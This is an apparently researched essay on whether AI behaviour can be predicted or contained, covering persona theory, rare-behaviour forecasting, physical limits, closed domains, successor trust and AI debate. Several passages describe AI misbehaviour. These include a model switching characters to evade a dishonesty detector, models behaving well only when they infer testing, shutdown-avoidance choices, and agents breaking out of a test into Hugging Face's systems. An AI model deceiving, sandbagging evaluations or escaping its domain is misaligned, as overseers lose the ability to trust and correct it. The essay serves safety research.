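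Other predictions are specific enough that an experiment could disprove them. Suppose a company wants its model to keep certain instructions secret. It could train the model to claim that it doesn't know them, or to say that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to give the first answer will make it more willing to lie about other things, because a liar is more likely to give that answer. They also predict that training a model to deny having any moral status could backfire if the model concludes that the Assistant believes otherwise and resents having to hide it. The essay cites no direct test of either prediction. The first would be fairly easy to test by training two copies of a model, one on each answer, and comparing their honesty on unrelated subjects.

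### Behaviour that belongs to no character

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a system does. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a task it liked, and tails meant it would be asked to plan a mass poisoning. The model had to continue the *user's* words, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant, yet it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model gave the two about equal chances on average. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected how the model predicted the words of other speakers.

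They also describe how a system could deceive people without any of its characters lying. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so a detector looking for signs of a dishonest character might find nothing.

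Critics expect such exceptions to become more common as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a model to resemble anything people have written. One reader gave the example of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that formed what the reader called parasitic relationships with some users. The reader doubted that the training text contained anything similar, and suspected that the model had learned during post-training how to keep people engaged.

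Another reader quoted *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which long training on difficult tasks gradually distorts an assistant's character. For instance, the assistant still thinks of itself as honest but stops counting convenient exceptions as lies. At first it gathers information and impresses people in order to be helpful, but later it does these things for their own sake. The reader and the essay's author agreed that such a system would still have something descended from the Assistant, but that it would resemble no character in the model's training text.

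### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a model with good character may do something terrible once in a million conversations, and a developer can't read that many before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks from much smaller samples, without any theory of the model's character.

Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that fails once may still have a small chance of working. They measure this chance for every request in a sample, look at how it rises among the most dangerous ones, and extend the trend. Let $p_n$ be the chance of success that only one request in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, they assume that

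$$-\ln p_n = C n^{-k}$$

and fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous requests in the sample.

Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. As $n$ grows from 100 to 1,000, the left side of the formula falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time $n$ grows tenfold, it reaches 4.1 when $n$ is 100,000, so one request in 100,000 should get a harmful answer at least 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

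The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude that are now long out of date. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how likely the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

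Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it questions with two possible answers. The forecasts of its highest chance of picking the bad answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, and these are the cases where developers most need a forecast. They acknowledge that a model may act differently in a more open-ended situation from how it answers such questions.

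The method assumes that later requests will be more numerous than those in the sample but of the same kind. This may hold for ordinary users for a while, but attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, and people find new uses for a model as it improves. The researchers also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled, while popular systems receive billions.

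### Would these regularities hold for a far more capable system?

Marks and colleagues offer a good reason to think that the Assistant will survive further training. Evolution usually adapts existing structures instead of building new ones, which is why wings, flippers and hands contain versions of the same bones. Training probably does the same. A model that can already imitate people with goals can easily use that ability to behave like a helpful assistant, so it has little need to develop goals of some other kind. They add that developers expanded post-training substantially in 2025, and their impression, which isn't based on a measurement, is that their account didn't become less useful.

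AlphaZero, by contrast, taught itself chess, so any goal it had did not come from a character in a text. The more of a system's ability comes from this kind of training, the less reason there is to expect it to have human motives. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training would create opportunities for non-human motives to develop, especially in work that no human has done, such as directly running hundreds of distant factories. Their comparison with bones can also support the critics, since someone who had seen only hands would have trouble predicting what a flipper is for.

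The critics' argument seems stronger for a system far beyond human ability, because human writing contains no examples of how to do what people can't do, so at least some of the system's skill would have to come from elsewhere. But a system can gain new skills without gaining new goals. Models already learn in post-training to operate software tools that no character in their pretraining data knew how to use, and Marks and colleagues see this as the Assistant learning a skill. The danger of new goals is greatest where training rewards behavior no decent character would show, such as cheating on a test that can't detect it. Researchers could look for new goals by giving copies of one model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and checking whether predictions based on the Assistant's character still come true in each.

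The method of Jones and colleagues is easier to carry over to new models, since developers can refit it to each one. Greater capability could still undermine it if a model can tell when people are testing it. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain notes to its code only during tests. The model then began adding these notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being tested. If a model behaved well only in tests, Jones and colleagues would have a misleading sample of its behavior, even if its users' requests stayed the same.

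## Containing a system without predicting its actions

Even when people can't forecast what a system will do, they may still be able to contain it. It is enough to know that nothing it can do would have an unacceptable effect. If $A$ is the set of actions open to the system, $R(a)$ is the result of action $a$, and $S$ is the set of results that people can accept, the requirement is

$$R(a) \in S \quad \text{for every } a \in A$$

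A chess program that can only output legal moves meets this condition, because the worst result is that its opponent loses.

Most useful systems can take some harmful actions. A program that can send emails, for example, can send a harmful one. People then need either a reason to think the system won't choose those actions or a way to check each action before it takes effect. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will cause harm. But a reason that covers only the system in question would be enough, as would a rule that blocks all harmful actions and some harmless ones.

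### Plans that people would not recognise

If a system is cognitively uncontainable, people can't list all the actions in $A$. Yudkowsky also describes a strong form, in which the agent knows facts that people don't and can use them to win with a strategy that people wouldn't recognise as winning even if they saw it in advance.

His example is cooling a house in the eleventh century. People at the time would have understood a plan to bring cold water from a river and run it over surfaces indoors. They wouldn't have understood a sketch of an air conditioner unless someone ran the machine or explained it. They didn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, or that electricity could drive a motor, and they couldn't have learned either from the sketch alone.

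So in the strong form, people may also be wrong about $R(a)$ for an action they can see. Someone could read a system's whole plan and approve it without understanding what it would do. This is a more serious problem for containment than failing to guess the plan, because it also affects people who review every plan in advance.

### Limits on any mind

Some limits apply to every agent, including one that people don't understand. Vinge argued that nobody could foresee what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In 1998, Hanson collected comments on Vinge's ideas in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commenter, the physicist Michael Nielsen, thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Nielsen proposed that people could at least work on excluding some possibilities, starting with whatever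 the laws of physics rule out.

Nielsen gave several examples. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a good reason to think that no AI will do it. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without new physics. Computer science provides limits too. One problem, called Succinct Circuit Value, is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. No ordinary computer can do this efficiently for every circuit, whoever programs it.

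Chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny differences grow exponentially, provides a limit that is easy to calculate. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a flat, frictionless table with three round bumpers at the corners of a triangle. Each has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between them is 5 cm. If the ball is slightly off its expected path, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the error widens as it travels to the next bumper. An initial error of $\epsilon_0$ grows after $N$ bounces to at least

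$$\epsilon_N = \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^{N} \epsilon_0 = 5^{N} \epsilon_0$$

If the initial error in the ball's position is the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, it grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

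Better instruments help little. Someone who can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about three bounces, and a measurement a million times more precise adds fewer than nine more. A superintelligence with a perfect simulation of the table would face the same limit.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply this reasoning to weather and human behaviour in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Single neurons can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely for long. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much chaos in neurons affects the brain as a whole. However, a system can persuade someone without predicting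 their every thought, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems are already better at persuasion than most experts.

The main reply is that the known limits still allow a lot of dangerous behaviour. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the argument from chaos would apply equally well to people, who make successful plans in the same chaotic world. How much better an AI could plan depends on whether people have already found nearly all of the world's useful regularities, and the post says there is no particular reason to think they have. It adds that an agent can sometimes remove the chaos instead of predicting it. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough will hold it upright.

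Pinball supports this reply. Heninger notes that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, so they rarely have to predict the chaotic part of the table. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way. Another reader, commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected that a capable system asked for plans would produce ones that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

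The critics seem right that these limits are too loose to contain anything by themselves. Relativity implies that an AI in London can't affect New York in less than about a fiftieth of a second, but so short a delay offers little protection. Every weapon people have built obeys the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room for a system to outperform people. Nielsen later came to worry about this room, and argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence will give to whoever uses it, whether or not the system itself escapes control.

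Physical limits still help rule out particular plans and check claims that a superintelligence could do anything. Their reliability depends on how well people know the physics. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that the absence of visible alien civilisations is weak evidence for some of these limits, because if faster-than-light travel were possible, for example, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived.

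### Closed domains

People can set much tighter limits on a system if they restrict what it can affect. In noughts and crosses they know every option, so even a perfect player can't surprise them with a win. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the player's options really are confined to the game. Every game runs on some computer, and every computer is part of the real world, where far more actions are possible.

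The evolutionary algorithm that built a radio shows why the condition matters. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that the algorithm used the tracks on a circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers, a solution it wouldn't have found on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Someone who studied the simulation could have correctly proved that no circuit on it would receive radio signals, but the real circuit would still have received them.

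So a domain is closed only under some description of it, and the description may leave out a feature that the system can use. How much this matters depends on the system. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player could be a table with one move for each position. It only looks up moves, so it is hard to see how it could exploit its physical surroundings. The process that produced the radio, however, tried many designs on real hardware and so found a feature that its designers had ignored.

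A capable AI system might find such features by accident, as that algorithm did, or by understanding its surroundings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, were taking a test that wasn't about Hugging Face's real systems. Closed domains are still useful, since many programs never affect anything outside their task. But people should be less confident in the boundary as the system inside it gets better at searching for options, even though that is when they most want it to hold.

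### Trusting a successor without knowing its actions

People might be able to prove that a system will never choose a harmful action, even when it could take one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff suggested that people who can't predict a smarter agent's actions may still be able to inspect its design and predict the consequences of running it.

Soares and Fallenstein consider an AI that builds a smarter successor or rewrites itself to be smarter. They think people are more likely to reach superintelligence this way than by designing it directly, so a lot would depend on how the first system judges its successor. By Vinge's principle, the first system can't check what the successor would do in every situation, so it has to reason more abstractly, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to planning a drive through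 an unfamiliar city, where you choose the route in advance and trust your future self to handle the details.

In a simple mathematical version, the successor may take an action only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will consider or what the proofs will look like. It wants to establish once and for all that whatever the successor does will be safe. If $\Box P$ means "the axioms prove $P$", the parent can try to reason like this about any action $a$:

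1. If the successor takes $a$, it has proved that $a$ is safe. This follows from its design.
2. If the axioms prove that $a$ is safe, then $a$ is safe. In symbols, $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \to \text{Safe}(a)$.
3. So if the successor takes $a$, then $a$ is safe.

This argument doesn't specify what $a$ is, so it would give the parent the guarantee it wants without any prediction. But a parent that uses the same axioms as the successor usually can't prove the second step, even though that step looks obvious.

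The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then they already prove $P$:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

The proof uses a sentence $S$ constructed to be equivalent to "if $S$ is provable, then $P$". Assume that the axioms prove $\Box P \to P$.

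1. Imagine that someone has a proof of $S$. They can then prove "if $S$ is provable, then $P$", which is equivalent to $S$. They can also prove that $S$ is provable, by pointing to the proof. Putting the two together gives a proof of $P$.
2. So if $S$ is provable, $P$ is provable. By the assumption, $P$ is then true.
3. That establishes "if $S$ is provable, then $P$", which is equivalent to $S$. So $S$ now has a proof.
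4. Since $S$ is provable, step 2 gives $P$.

All of these steps work inside the axioms, so the axioms prove $P$.

For the parent, $P$ is "action $a$ is safe". If the parent can prove that the successor's proof would be trustworthy, then by Löb's theorem it can prove that $a$ is safe without the successor. It can therefore give this kind of trust only to actions it could have approved itself, but the point of building a smarter successor was to go beyond those. If the parent adopted the second step as a rule for every sentence, it could prove every sentence, including false ones such as "$0 = 1$". In Soares and Fallenstein's informal version of the problem, an agent would like to reason that its successor thinks as it does and that its own thinking is sound, so the successor's must be sound too, but this reasoning leads to contradictions.

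One way around the theorem is to give the successor weaker axioms. The parent can then have an extra axiom that everything the successor's axioms prove is true, and the second step follows. But the successor lacks that axiom, so it can approve only a successor with still weaker axioms. A parent that starts with five such axioms can approve only five generations.

Agents could also trust their future selves without a proof. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this tends to make agents consistent but unreliable. For example, an agent might have to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it trusts that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does something else. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button.

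Researchers have found partial solutions that avoid both failures, but only for simplified agents. Demski and Garrabrant reported in 2019 that these solutions covered limited ways of making decisions, such as looking for any option that is good enough. Replacing proof with probability doesn't automatically remove the problem. Soares and Fallenstein note that many of the same obstacles appear in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

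Löb's theorem is a weaker obstacle for systems that don't demand proof. Today's language models don't prove that their actions are safe before taking them, and people trust pilots and surgeons on the basis of evidence. An AI could be 99.9% confident in its successor after testing it. But small risks accumulate over many generations. If each of 1,000 successive versions has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that none does is about 37% ($0.999^{1000}$). Even a complete proof would show only that the actions are safe under some formal definition of "safe" and some model of the world, which may have the same kind of gap as the simulated circuit board.

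Demski and Garrabrant also discuss a guarantee that works with probabilities from the start, called quantilisation. It begins with a source of actions that people already trust, such as the things a human might do in the same job. The system ranks these actions by how useful it thinks they are, keeps only the top fraction $f$, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how common each is in the source. In the worst case, all the harmful actions are in the top fraction, so

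$$P(\text{harm}) \le \frac{P(\text{harm from the trusted source})}{f}$$

If one in a million of the source's actions is harmful and the system keeps the top 1%, the chance of harm is at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which action the system will pick or which actions are harmful.

This comes close to containment without prediction, but it works only for fairly ordinary actions. If only one in a billion of the source's actions would solve the problem, the system has to keep about a billionth of them, and the limit on harm rises above 100%, so it rules nothing out. For example, an eleventh-century builder would hardly ever come up with an air conditioner by chance. The guarantee therefore disappears for exactly the strategies that make a system strongly uncontainable. Demski and Garrabrant add that someone has to supply the trusted source, and that such a system has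 no special reason to build successors that follow the same rule.

### Checking a proposal

People can also ask a system for a proposal and check it before anyone acts on it. Checking a proposal can be much easier than finding one. For example, to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, you could divide it by each prime number in turn, and you would succeed on the 23rd attempt. If someone tells you that the answer is 83 and 97, you only have to do one multiplication.

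The difference is much greater for larger numbers. In 2020 researchers used many machines to factor a particular 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. An ordinary laptop can check their answer in a tiny fraction of a second. Nobody has proved that factoring must be this hard, but no one has published a fast method for ordinary computers.

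Someone checking a number's factors doesn't need to know how they were found or trust whoever found them. Vinge's principle is no obstacle here, because a person can recognise a correct answer without being able to produce it. A less capable person could therefore safely use a far more capable system for such problems, as long as the system can affect only its answer.

Factoring is unusually easy to check, though, because multiplication tests everything that matters about the answer. The people with the air-conditioner sketch had no such test short of building the machine and seeing whether the house got cooler, and carrying out a plan is a bad way to find out whether it is harmful. Even a perfect test can be applied to the wrong claim, which is why outsiders still wanted to confirm that the code for the Riemann hypothesis proof stated the right one.

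A good explanation can make a proposal easier to check. An air conditioner works partly because a liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates, and anyone in the eleventh century could have tested that by wetting their hand and blowing on it. If someone could have broken the whole explanation into equally simple claims, people who could never have invented the machine might have been able to judge it.

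### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to get AI systems to do this breaking down. Two systems would argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Each would point out flaws in the other's case, and they would narrow the dispute until the judge could settle what remained.

They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes Franco and Gershenson's safety question for agents with bounded memory and running time. But perfect play can require unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

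Debaters with limited computing power face what Beth Barnes called the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can make an argument that is wrong somewhere, while the opponent has no efficient way to find out where. Factoring provides an example. Suppose that Alice claims a 250-digit number is prime. Bob knows she is wrong, because a fast test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor up to its square root, splits that range into ten parts, and claims that none of the ten contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If he guesses, Alice splits that part into ten again. If only one part contains a factor each time, his chance of following the lie all the way down is about one in $10^{125}$. (The judge could run the fast test too, but most questions don't have one.)

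*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this by requiring arguments to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the supporting claims don't overturn the conclusion. An honest debater with a stable argument can always win, while a dishonest one loses on average, even if nobody can find the flaw. However, the method also rejects true conclusions that have only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

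*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims to argue about next. After an agreed number of rounds, a human judges whichever claim they have reached.

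They illustrate it with a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice asserts of 66 that they are correct and support the claim. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are false. Without knowing where the errors are, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If Alice had made the assertion about only 50 papers, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding that error would be one in 50.

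The method measures this sensitivity with a number $\rho$. Bob chooses a probability $p_i$ of picking each smaller claim $i$, and he wants the best chance of catching Alice in the worst case. Let $B$ stand for any set of her assertions that would change the conclusion if they were all wrong. Then

$$\frac{1}{\rho} = \max_{p}\ \min_{B} \sum_{i \in B} p_i$$

$\rho$ is about 4 for the argument with 66 papers and 50 for the one with 50. Bob's chance of following a lie to the end over $d$ rounds is at least $1/\rho^{d}$. With three rounds and a $\rho$ of 4, that is one in 64, so repeating the debate about 300 times would catch a lying Alice with 99% probability. If each claim rested on 99 smaller ones, checking them all would mean judging 970,299 claims.

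Li and colleagues improve on the 2025 result in two ways. Their guarantee holds for each individual question, while the earlier one held only on average. In their method, honest play is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In the earlier method, Bob always had a winning reply to a dishonest Alice, but that reply could depend on her strategy in complicated ways, which would make it harder to train a system to find it. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can solve the same problem with substantially fewer human judgments if it treats the human as a black box, meaning that it can ask questions but can't exploit any pattern in the answers.

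The guarantee assumes that Alice can find an argument for a true claim that is stable at every level. It also assumes that everyone agrees on how the smaller claims support the larger one, and that people can verify that they do. Most importantly for containment, the mathematics treats the human's final judgments as the standard of truth, so a false claim counts as true if it is chosen so well that the judge would accept it. Debate may reduce this risk by making the final claims simple, but the theorem doesn't show that a judge will be right about simple claims when a very persuasive system has selected them.

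Safety claims may also be especially hard to support with stable arguments. The natural way to argue that a plan with 1,000 steps will do no harm is to argue that each step is harmless. One harmful step would make the conclusion false, so $\rho$ is 1,000, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive even if the plan is safe. Alice would do better with several independent reasons, each enough by itself to make the whole plan safe. The conclusion would then be false only if every reason failed, so $\rho$ would be 1 and Bob could test any of them. Whether such reasons exist depends on the plan, and the theorem doesn't show Alice how to find them.
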